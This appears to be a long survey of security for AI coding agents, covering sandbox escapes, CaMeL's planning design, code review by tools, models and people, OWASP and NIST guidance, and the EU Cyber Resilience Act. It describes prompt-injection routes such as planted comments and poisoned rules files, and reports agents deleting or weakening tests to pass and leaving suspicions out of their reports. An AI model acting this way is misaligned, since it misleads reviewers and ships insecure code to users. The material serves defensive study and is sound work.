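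The files an agent writes can also weaken the sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes weaknesses in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, most of which arose because trusted programs outside the sandbox later used something the agent had written inside it. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google downgraded the two findings about its products, while other vendors released patches. Patches can fix individual weaknesses, but developers will still use an agent's files outside the sandbox, since that is why they asked for them.

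### Planning without untrusted data

A more ambitious design keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, uses two models and an ordinary program. For example, a developer might ask it to label issue 412 by severity and email a summary to the project's lead.

The planning model sees only this request, not the issue. It writes a short, ordinary program that fetches the issue, asks a second model for its severity and a summary, applies the label and sends the email. The second model reads the issue but has no tools. A sentence planted in the issue can distort the summary, but it cannot add a step or change the recipient.

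The program also keeps track of where each value came from. In simplified form, let *S*(*x*) be the set of sources behind a value *x*. If the program calculates *z* from *x* and *y*, then

*S*(*z*) = *S*(*x*) ∪ *S*(*y*)

and a tool *t* may use *z* only if

*S*(*z*) ⊆ *A*(*t*)

where *A*(*t*) is the set of sources that the security policy allows for that tool. The policy can also set separate limits for each input to a tool. The email's text may come from the issue, for instance, while its address may come only from the developer. CaMeL keeps this record of sources outside the model, where a planted sentence cannot alter it.

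Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools. The proof covers which actions the agent takes and which data those actions use, but not whether any summary it writes is accurate.

This design suits programming poorly. To fix a bug, an agent usually has to read the code, run it and choose its next step from the error message, so the planning model cannot write the whole plan in advance. It could hand the repair to the model that reads outside text, but the repaired function would then come from an untrusted source. CaMeL could require approval before anyone merged the function, but it could not check whether the function was secure.

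The record of sources would at least show the team where outside text might have influenced the code. That could be most of the code, because coding agents read library code, documentation and program output in almost every task.

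## Checking code after it is generated

Since no earlier defence guarantees secure code, a team also has to check what the assistant wrote. Each kind of check examines something different.

| Check | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | Whether the program gives the right results for chosen inputs | Harmful inputs that nobody chose |
| Static analysis | The source code, without running it, for known unsafe patterns | Flaws that match no pattern, such as a missing permission check |
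| Security tests | How the running program responds to attacks | Attacks that nobody wrote a test for |
| Review by a model | The change, its description and related code | Flaws that the model overlooks or misdiagnoses |
| Review by a person | The same material, with knowledge of what the project needs | Flaws in code that the reviewer skims |

### Why working code can be vulnerable

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent for a function that lets customers download their invoices. The agent writes this:

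```
def download_invoice(user, number):
    if user is None:
        return "Please log in"
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    if invoice is None:
        return "Not found"
    return invoice.pdf
```

The shop then runs four tests:

| Kind of test | Request | Correct response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | A visitor who has not logged in asks for invoice 1041 | "Please log in" | Pass |
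| Functional | Anna asks for invoice 1041, which is hers | The invoice | Pass |
| Functional | Anna asks for invoice 9999, which does not exist | "Not found" | Pass |
| Security | Anna asks for invoice 1042, which is Ben's | "Not found" | Fail: she receives Ben's invoice |

The function never checks who owns the invoice. Without the security test, the shop would have seen three passes and released it. A static analyser would probably miss the flaw too, because no line is unsafe in itself and nothing in the code shows that invoices are private. An agent could omit this check by oversight or because planted text discouraged it, and the test results would be the same.

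Real agents make similar mistakes. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent repairing a program that built a system command from a user's input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The repair passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs. The researchers confirmed 170 such failures in 1,030 runs, and in 48.2% of the failures the agent had left out a necessary security control. They used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

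Newer agents can still write insecure code when told to test their work. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each of 48 tasks in five separate sessions and was told to verify that the code compiled and behaved as specified. The code worked in 94.2% of attempts, but for six tasks it was insecure in all five sessions. When the agent was also told to write secure code, the share of secure results rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell to 88.8%.

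Security tests address the gap directly, but they can't rule out every vulnerability. Sun and colleagues point out that a failed test guarantees that a vulnerability exists, but no set of tests can try every malicious input. For example, a test in which Anna requests Ben's invoice would not show whether she could also change his address.

### Screening code automatically

A team could instead run all generated code through automatic detectors and block whatever they flag. Munir and colleagues tried this on the vulnerable code from their comment experiment, about 6,000 outputs from ten models. They tested Bandit, the small language model Phi-3, and a taint analyser, which traces whether a visitor's input reaches a sensitive operation.

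| Screen | Share caught, original figure | Share caught, corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| Taint analyser | 32.1% | 31.4% |
| Phi-3 | 71.0% | 67.9% |
| All three together | 78.4% | 74.5% |

By the original figures, about 22 in every 100 vulnerable outputs passed all three screens. By the corrected figures, about 25 or 26 did.

The correction is necessary because the three screens also helped decide which outputs counted as vulnerable. Let *Fᵢ* be the outputs that screen *i* flags, and *V* all the outputs that at least one of the study's five detectors flags. The original figure is

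coverage = |*Fᵢ*| ÷ |*V*|

Everything in *Fᵢ* is automatically in *V*. If Phi-3 flags a harmless function by mistake, the function counts as vulnerable and Phi-3 gets credit for catching it. The corrected figure uses *V*₋ᵢ, the outputs flagged by at least one of the other detectors:

corrected coverage = |*Fᵢ* ∩ *V*₋ᵢ| ÷ |*V*₋ᵢ|

Out of every 100 outputs in *V*, Phi-3 flagged 71 and missed 29. Its corrected rate implies that other detectors also flagged about 61 of the 71, since 61 ÷ (61 + 29) ≈ 68%. The other ten or so counted as vulnerable only because Phi-3 flagged them.

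This removes the circularity but does not show how many real flaws the screens caught, because no person checked the verdicts. The outputs that passed all three screens counted as vulnerable only because one of the two remaining detectors had flagged them. Those detectors look for hand-written patterns and exposed secrets. Some of their findings may be false alarms, and flaws that all five detectors missed are not counted, so the true share caught could be higher or lower than 74.5%. The experiment also did not measure how often the screens would block secure versions of the same web applications.

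Static analysis can do much worse on flaws that its rules do not cover. In *Broken by Default* (2026), CodeQL flagged none of 90 pieces of AI-written code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. The sample included only code whose flaws the solver could prove, so CodeQL's detection rate on ordinary code would be different. Static analysis is still worth running because it takes few resources and catches some serious mistakes, but a clean report is weak evidence that code is secure.

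### Review by a model

Phi-3 caught more flaws than the conventional tools, and current models are far more capable. Agents can often find flaws in their own code when asked to review it, but reviewing a change to a large project is harder because a flaw may depend on code outside the change.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. The changes came from nine projects written in C, C++ or Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The researchers traced each vulnerability from its eventual fix back through the project's history to the change that had caused it. In most cases, they confirmed this by running the same attack on three versions of the program. The attack had to fail before the change, work after it, and fail again once they had added the fix.

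Each agent received the change, its description and the project's code, with no hint about the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the reports and gave credit only to those that explained the actual cause. The agents also reviewed a repaired version of every change.

| Model | Vulnerabilities found | Repaired changes in which it still reported a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 82.6% |
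| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 97.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 75.8% |

These are good results for the leading models, since every one of these flaws had got past whatever checks the project used at the time. They are also clearly better than those in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025), which found that Copilot's reviewer often missed critical flaws such as SQL injection and mostly commented on minor matters such as style.

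The right-hand column is not a false-alarm rate, because a repaired change may contain other real flaws and nobody checked whether the extra reports were correct. The scoring required the original flaw to be present, so the judge never counted a report on a repaired change as detecting it. Yang and colleagues state that the study does not measure false alarms.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported at least one problem in 259 of the 265 vulnerable changes and in 226 of the repaired ones, so a team cannot simply block every change the model flags. Somebody has to read the reports and decide which are right.

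In 68% of the cases where an agent missed a flaw, it reported a different problem in the same file. A developer might fix that problem and assume the file was safe. Agents also found only about half of the logic errors on average, compared with 73% of the memory-safety flaws. The missing ownership check in the invoice function is a logic error, but these results are for systems code and may not carry over to web applications.

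Using several models helps less than their individual rates suggest. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all eight would miss a given flaw would be the product of their miss rates:

0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × … × 0.675 ≈ 0.0002

Across 265 flaws, this comes to about 0.05 flaws that every model missed, but the actual number was 23. Some flaws are probably hard for all current models, although errors by the judge could also contribute.

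The software around the model also affects the detection rate. Anthropic's security-review program raised Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 percentage points on the 260 changes it completed, at about ten times the cost. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

### Review by a person

Developers may not notice when AI-written code is insecure. In a 2023 study of 47 people, Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that it was secure.

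In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security-related tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them produce working code, but none wrote a fully secure solution in either condition, even though they knew the researchers would assess security. Many did not realise that their code was insecure.

There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers catch vulnerabilities in AI-written changes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that reviewers of open-source projects often missed recurring weaknesses while rejecting other changes over minor issues. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. The developers were more likely to accept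 incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, while labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect.

Labels did seem to matter in another experiment. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four vulnerabilities. Language models had written both fixes, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one. Most participants ignored the label, but some switched to the supposedly human fix. The study measured preferences rather than detection, though a fix's supposed author is a poor guide to its security.

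The better evidence concerns workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

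The total number of pull requests also grew, so the amount of code without close human review increased much faster than these percentages did. Of every 100 pull requests at the start, about 61 had no written comment from a human reviewer. If the percentages and the total have the same starting point, those 100 pull requests later became 310, of which about 245 had no such comment, or four times as many.

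The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is much more reassuring about ordinary bugs than about security, because customers would quickly complain if they could not download their invoices, but the missing ownership check might go unnoticed until somebody exploited it. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so its experience may not be typical.

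Review of agents' work has become more common in some open-source projects. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of the projects that received pull requests from agents merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did so in February 2026. Reviewers also say they are stricter with AI-written changes. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 43.9% said they would block such a change if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a change written by a person. The company's records show that these stated intentions are hard to act on when the queue has tripled.

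AI reviewers have not clearly reduced that queue. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, found no evidence that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers' overall workload rose after their projects adopted Copilot's reviewer, as both people and bots submitted more changes.

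### Changes that nobody requested

Agents also give reviewers more to read by making changes the task did not require. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 successful fixes that 18 models wrote for problems in real Python projects. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the project's developers had. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a reviewer may welcome.

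To find unnecessary code, the researchers undid one block of changes at a time and ran the task's tests again. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's fix were unneeded by this measure, slightly less than in the developers' own fixes. In further checks, 89% of the unneeded blocks changed what the program did, so most were not just tidying.

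This definition can classify necessary security code as unneeded. If the agent had included the ownership check in the invoice function, the three functional tests would still have passed with the check removed, so this method would have counted it as unneeded. An unrequested block can therefore be a backdoor, a harmless extra or an essential security check. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the tests miss some necessary behaviour and treat their figure as an upper limit.

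Automatic removal is risky for the same reason. When the researchers removed code using the tests available to the agent, they eliminated 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what they removed was needed. A reviewer has to read the extra code, and smaller tasks make that easier. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), nearly 40% of agents' pull requests combined several tasks, and excessive size was among the three most common reasons for rejection.

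### Checks that planted text cannot influence

A check is independent of the text that shaped the code if that text cannot change the check's result. Suppose an attacker plants a comment stating that another part of the shop's program has already confirmed who owns each invoice. The comment might lead an agent to leave out the code that verifies ownership, but the security test would still show that Anna can receive Ben's invoice.

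Tests that run the program are therefore independent if their author worked from the project's requirements and the agent cannot edit them. A test that only inspects the source text may not be independent. When Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, their experts found that some existing security tests would pass vulnerable code if it contained certain comments. The experts rewrote the tests to observe the program's behaviour and confirmed that the new tests rejected vulnerable code even when its comments contained the lines of the correct fix.

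Tests written by the coding agent are not independent, because an agent that accepts the false claim about invoices has no reason to test it. Even without an attacker, agents' tests were weaker than the benchmark's own. When Goel and colleagues inserted small artificial bugs into the finished code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them and the benchmark's tests caught 77.1%.

Static analysis is a largely independent check because it follows fixed rules, and arguments in a comment don't affect how it applies them. The team has to prevent the agent from changing the analyser's settings.

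Surrounding text can bias a model that reviews code as well as the model that wrote it. Reviewing the code in a new session removes the original conversation and can leave out a suspect rules file, but the comments, names and description of the change remain.

Human review is only a partly independent check. A reviewer will not mistake a planted comment for a command, but may well believe a plausible excuse for a missing check. The reviewer may also rely on a model's account of the change. In the *Level Up!* survey, 79% of respondents who described how they used AI for review said it helped them understand pull requests or guided their review.

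An independent check can still miss most flaws. Bandit, for example, had a detection rate of about 21%. For the invoice function, the most dependable check is the test in which Anna asks for Ben's invoice. It enforces a rule that the shop can set before the agent writes any code, though the shop would need a separate test for every other rule it cares about.

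## Security standards and guidance for AI coding tools

Published guidance recommends many of these limits and checks. Almost all of it is voluntary, and only some of it is specific enough for teams to confirm they have complied.

### OWASP's advice on coding agents

The most detailed guidance for people who use these tools is the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security. The cheat sheet covers agents that run commands, install packages and submit changes, often with the developer's full permissions and automatic approval turned on.

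OWASP's guidance starts by mapping the trust boundaries between the coding agent and the developer, the project's contents, the model's supplier, MCP servers, and the automated build system, which may hold an organisation's secrets. The map covers what the agent sends out as well as what it takes in, whereas Munir and colleagues drew their boundary around incoming text. Their scheme treats a developer's own password file as trusted text, but the file crosses one of OWASP's boundaries when the agent sends it to the model's supplier.

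According to the cheat sheet, issues, comments, error messages and tool responses all become instructions when an agent reads them. This isn't always true, since models in several of the experiments ignored planted text. It is still a sensible design assumption, because a team can't know in advance which planted text its model will follow.

OWASP advises teams to treat all repository content as untrusted, give the agent only the files it needs, and look for unexpected changes after the agent reads outside text.

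Changes to rules files should get as much scrutiny as changes to the build pipeline. Someone should approve each one, including any the agent makes, and an automatic check should flag them in every pull request. OWASP also recommends searching existing rules for instructions that weaken security controls. Such a search would catch a crude attack but could easily miss the malicious files that Santos de Moura and colleagues wrote, which never mentioned security.

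Teams should keep a list of approved servers for tool connections, save a copy of each tool's definition, and compare later versions with it. The comparison would reveal if a server changed a tool's description after approval. It would not have revealed the fake Sentry report, which arrived as data through a tool whose description had not changed.

The advice on sandboxes is to run agents in containers, virtual machines or temporary cloud workspaces, without access to password stores or long-lived keys. Agents on build systems should have the fewest permissions their job allows, receive pull request text only after it has been filtered, and get approval before they push code or change a workflow.

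OWASP also advises treating one agent's output as untrusted when another agent receives it. Under Meta's Rule of Two, one agent can still copy a malicious issue into documentation that a second agent reads the next day. OWASP's advice would close that gap, but to apply it, the team would need a record of which documentation an agent had written.

The OWASP cheat sheet also covers the generated code. Agents sometimes make a failing test suite pass by deleting or weakening tests, so OWASP recommends that a person review every change an agent makes to a test. It also recommends writing the tests for login, permissions and input checks by hand. This fits the evidence that agents' own tests are weaker and cannot serve as an independent check.

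### How the advice compares with the experiments

OWASP advises blocking outbound network access when the agent doesn't need it for the current task. This is one of the best-supported controls. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, blocking the network stopped nearly every attack that depended on a connection, but tasks that needed the network often failed, so it matters that OWASP limits its advice to tasks that don't need access.

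The advice on filtering is less precise. OWASP recommends tools that "sanitise or flag" likely injections, so a team could follow this advice by installing a phrase detector and still be exposed. Flagging suspicious wording produced mostly false alarms on GitHub and missed most attacks in the agent gptme. Removing hidden comments would have stopped every attack in the GitHub census.

OWASP also recommends scanning pull requests for invisible characters. Scanning the READMEs in the census this way would have raised nearly 1,800 alarms and found only one hidden instruction. The check makes more sense for rules files, because a project has few of them and those written in English seldom need invisible characters.

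Human approval has the weakest support. OWASP says a developer should approve all AI-generated code before it is merged, and treats approval as a sign that the developer has "reviewed and understood the change". But most of Anthropic's testers failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on a shrinking share of changes.

The cheat sheet also warns against replacing human review with AI review. Anthropic's automatic check did far better than its testers at reviewing commands, which is evidence against that advice. Code may be different because a reviewer who knows the project can notice a missing business rule, such as the check on who owns an invoice. But we have no good figure for how often reviewers notice such omissions, so OWASP's preference for human review rests on judgement. Its insistence that a named person remain accountable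 for the code is easier to defend, because accountability doesn't depend on that person catching every flaw.

### OWASP's lists of risks

OWASP also publishes two lists of the main risks in AI software. One, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, covers applications of large language models (LLMs) and is for developers, software architects and security staff. The current edition, released on 3 August (OWASP, 2026), ranks prompt injection first, as the 2025 edition did.

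Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the OWASP ranking and a collection of real incidents for one quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The collection held 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

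This may be right, but the count would also be low if few people were attacking, and the GitHub census found very few attacks. Some successful attacks may also go unrecognised. If a planted comment leads an assistant to write a vulnerable function, the result looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and anyone who reports it will probably describe it as one. The first-place ranking therefore reflects practitioners' concern about prompt injection rather than its frequency.

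The new edition of OWASP's list puts insecure generated code under Improper Output Handling, which fell from fifth place to tenth (Respan, 2026). OWASP decided against a separate category because thin new categories would have fragmented the list. The entry also covers other unsafe uses of a model's output, such as displaying it on a web page without checking it, so its rank does not measure how common insecure code is. But a team that works down the list could start with prompt injection and not address the insecure code that results from it until the end.

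OWASP's eighth entry, Hidden Context Exposure, has a confusing name. It covers outsiders reading the system prompt, tool definitions or other material that the user doesn't see, while the experiments on coding assistants mostly concern hidden material that influences the model. Following OWASP's advice to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context protects secrets, but it doesn't stop a poisoned rules file from influencing the model.

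The numbers also change between editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026, so a security report that cites "LLM06" without a year is ambiguous.

The second list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), applies when a model acts through tools. It illustrates most of its ten risks with real incidents. Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) covers hidden prompts that redirect an agent, and Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) covers planted material that keeps affecting it. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) covers polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions. The list also introduces the principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, summarises as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

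Generated code comes under Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this as agents generating or executing unsafe code "without proper isolation or review". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI05* includes code that looks legitimate but hides malicious logic. The category mainly concerns code that runs while the agent is working and compromises the computer it runs on. Isolation would not stop the invoice function, which would run safely in any sandbox and leak Ben's invoice only after the shop had released the code.

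OWASP has one list of security risks for applications that use a model as a component and another for models that act on their own. A coding agent acts when it runs commands, but it also outputs code that other people will use, so a company that builds or deploys one needs both lists.

Neither list enforces anything. On 2 September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had been given an Agent Control Standard, which is meant to extend OWASP's guidance to practical enforcement while agents run. OWASP's *Resources Library* describes the aim as agents that people can inspect and trace. The library also includes a "crosswalk" that links 51 AI vulnerabilities to controls in other frameworks. The crosswalk will save compliance staff time, but it doesn't show that those controls work.

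### NIST's framework and its AI profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a broader framework for software in general, the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). NIST recommends it to software producers for reducing vulnerabilities, and to buyers as a common vocabulary for questioning suppliers. Version 1.1 dates from February 2022, seven months before the term "prompt injection" became common. Its practices include code review and testing, which apply whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code.

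NIST published *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata et al., 2025) as a draft revision on 17 December 2025. It planned to finish the revision by 31 March 2026, but still listed version 1.1 as final that month. In a presentation on the draft, NIST described two new practices, one on continuous improvement and one on reliable updates, neither of which directly concerns prompt injection.

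The practice on updates recommends that customers control updates where possible, which is relevant to Plugin4Shell. Customers had chosen an exact version of a plugin, but the agents could still install something else. A vendor that followed the practice would need to test whether a customer's choice of version had any effect.

*NIST SP 800-218A*, which Booth, Souppaya and colleagues published in July 2024, extends the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to generative AI. It supplements SSDF version 1.1 and is meant to be used with it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for the document. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still listed the document as a final publication in March 2026.

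Despite its title, the profile is mainly for organisations that build AI models or put them into products, rather than businesses that use AI tools to write code. It does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated code, since it assumes that producers will check all source code for vulnerabilities before use. This rule is sound, but it does not address the volume of generated code or the hidden context that shaped it.

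NIST has also begun work on securing agents. In August 2025, it proposed *control overlays* for AI systems, which adapt selected controls from its existing security catalogue to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing agents. Overlays could be more useful to coding teams than a general framework because they start from controls that many organisations already apply and audit.

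### Guidance from the NCSC, ETSI and OpenSSF

David C argued in a publication from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. For a coding tool, this means limiting what a misled model can do instead of relying on it to recognise every attack. OWASP took the same position in its 2026 list, advising readers to "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

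ETSI, a European standards organisation, issued EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The standard was developed from a UK government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement. It addresses indirect prompt injection, among other risks. Because it concerns the security of the AI system itself, the vendor of a coding assistant could follow it and still sell a product that writes vulnerable code.

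On 1 August, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a guide with sample security instructions that developers can give their AI coding assistants. Some are specific, such as using prepared statements for database queries, choosing an established Java component for password hashing, and never suggesting that a developer turn off certain protections. Others are general, such as following the principles of OWASP's list for web applications.

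Security instructions help, as the one-sentence reminder in the tests by Wu, Ge and colleagues showed. OpenSSF's specific instructions might help more, because concrete text has usually influenced models more than general advice has, but those tests did not use OpenSSF's wording. OpenSSF's instructions refer to access control in general terms, so an agent is unlikely to learn from them who may download an invoice, and the shop would have to add that rule itself.

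### How CWE and ATLAS classify prompt injection

The CWE catalogue lists prompt injection as a weakness in the product that builds the prompt. CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", covers products whose prompts leave the model unable to distinguish outside text from the developer's directives. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists prompt injection as an attacker technique, AML.T0051, "LLM Prompt Injection", with direct and indirect forms.

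A single incident can need three labels. Suppose planted text causes a shop's coding assistant to leave out the ownership check on invoices. The attack is AML.T0051, the assistant's weakness is CWE-1427, and the flaw in the shop's software is CWE-639, which covers users who reach other people's records by changing an identifier. If the shop records only CWE-639, it will fix the function but may leave the planted text in place.

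The word "neutralization" in CWE-1427's name may also mislead readers by suggesting that a programmer can make the input harmless, as parameterised queries do for SQL. Respan reports that OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection notes that prompts have no clean equivalent. A static analyser can find places where outside text enters a prompt, but almost every coding assistant has such places by design.

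### Comparison of the documents

| Document | Addressed to | Status | Unreviewed inputs | Insecure generated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, coding cheat sheet | Developers and teams that use coding agents | Voluntary | Treat as untrusted, filter, and limit permissions | Human review and independent tests |
| OWASP, LLM Top 10 (2026) | Developers, architects and security staff | Voluntary | Prompt injection, ranked first | Part of the entry ranked tenth |
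| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, agentic Top 10 | Builders and defenders of agents | Voluntary | Goal hijack, supply chain, and poisoned memory or context | Unexpected Code Execution, mainly while the agent works |
| NIST, SSDF 1.1 | Software producers and buyers | Voluntary unless a contract or rule requires it | Covers third-party components, not prompts | General code review and testing |
| *NIST SP 800-218A* | Producers and buyers of AI models and systems | As for the SSDF | Checks on training data, among others | Same checks as for human-written code |
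| NCSC article on prompt injection | Organisations that build on language models | Voluntary | Assume that some attacks will succeed | Not its subject |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and operators of AI systems | Voluntary, with formal requirements that an assessor can use | Addresses indirect prompt injection | Not its subject |
| OpenSSF, assistant instructions | Developers who write instructions for assistants | Voluntary | Not the focus of its sample instructions | Tells the assistant which secure methods to use |

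None of these documents certifies that an assistant writes secure code. Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced an "adoption challenge" that offers certification to organisations that put the agentic list into practice, but it covers their methods rather than an assistant's code. The guidance is voluntary, though according to Respan, auditors and large customers treat OWASP's material as a baseline.

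### Demands that nobody can verify as worded

Some of the guidance describes an attitude or a fact that a team can't observe, so the team can't verify whether it has complied. The right-hand column lists suggested replacements that a team could check.

| Demand | Problem | A version that a team could check |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all repository content as untrusted (OWASP) | It does not specify what the software must do | Any job that reads outsiders' issues holds no secrets and cannot change code |
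| Give the agent the minimum context (OWASP) | The agent chooses many files as it works, and nobody knows the minimum beforehand | The agent can open only the folders on a written list |
| Verify that malicious content did not influence a build agent (OWASP) | Influence may leave no visible trace | Every change must pass security tests that the agent cannot edit |
| Approve only changes that the developer understands (OWASP) | A record of approval does not show understanding | The reviewer names the security rules that the change affects and the test for each |
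| Follow OWASP's principles when suggesting code (OpenSSF) | The principles do not define a pass or a fail | The code passes a stated set of tests for access control and injection |

The demand about influence is the hardest to meet. An agent's account is poor evidence, since the agents that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested usually left their suspicions out of the final message. To measure influence properly, a team would have to run the task many times with and without the suspect text. A team with little time to review a single pull request can only check the code itself.

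Other guidance is already easy to verify. OWASP recommends blocking packages below a minimum age, requiring particular reviewers for rules files, and flagging deleted tests, all of which are settings an auditor can inspect and test.

A team can test whether its setup follows OWASP's advice to assume that the model will be fooled. It can run a script with the agent's permissions that tries to read a dummy key, contact an outside server and push a change. If any attempt succeeds, a misled agent could do the same. To test its defenses against insecure code, the team can remove a security check from a copy of the project, submit the change as if an agent had written it, and see whether the tests or reviewers stop it.

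## Legal duties and proof of compliance

The company that ships a product is usually responsible for vulnerable code in it, even if an AI assistant wrote that code. Regulators and injured customers deal mainly with whoever put the product on the market. The assistant's vendor has duties for the assistant itself. The developer who approved the code normally answers to an employer or a project, not to a regulator.

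### Which software the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. It defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. A company that markets software under its own name is therefore still responsible for meeting these requirements when a coding tool writes the code.

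The Act covers products that users install or otherwise receive, along with any remote processing the manufacturer provides that the product needs to work. Software that people use only over the internet usually falls outside it, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the European Commission's non-binding guidance.

The online shop's invoice function never checks who owns an invoice. If customers reach it only through an ordinary website, the CRA doesn't apply. But the CRA does apply if the shop also offers a phone app that calls the same function, because the server behind the app then counts as part of the product. Data protection law applies either way, because invoices contain personal data.

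The Act has no category for coding assistants, so the answers below apply its general rules.

| Software | Probably within the CRA? |
|---|---|
| The shop's website, with no app | No |
| The shop's phone app and the server it needs | Yes |
| A coding agent that developers install, with the vendor's own model running remotely | Yes, including the remote model |
| The same kind of agent with another company's model | The installed program is, but the model service may not be |
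| A coding assistant that works only in a browser | Usually no |
| A free agent that one person publishes as a hobby | No |

Most duties apply from 11 December 2027. From that date, manufacturers must document a risk assessment, design the product accordingly and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Breaches of the main duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

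The risk assessment limits which risks a manufacturer may accept in its threat model. Orrick notes that manufacturers must measure risks against the Act's requirements, not against their own risk tolerance or costs. A software shop may decide that checking every issue for planted text isn't worth the time, but cost alone would not justify shipping an insecure app.

The Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which could be difficult for vendors of coding assistants. Its definition of a vulnerability seems broad enough to include prompt injection, which nobody knows how to eliminate. Regulators are unlikely to ban every assistant for this reason, because the requirement depends on the risk assessment and allows some risk to remain. But if the available measures can't address a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design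 or remove a function.

The other requirement is a secure default configuration. In more than half of the cases Zhu and colleagues confirmed, users had to turn the protection on themselves. Vendors may find those defaults hard to defend after 2027.

### What manufacturers must report

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and Jones Day (2026) notes that they also cover products already on the market. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a single online platform for reporting both.

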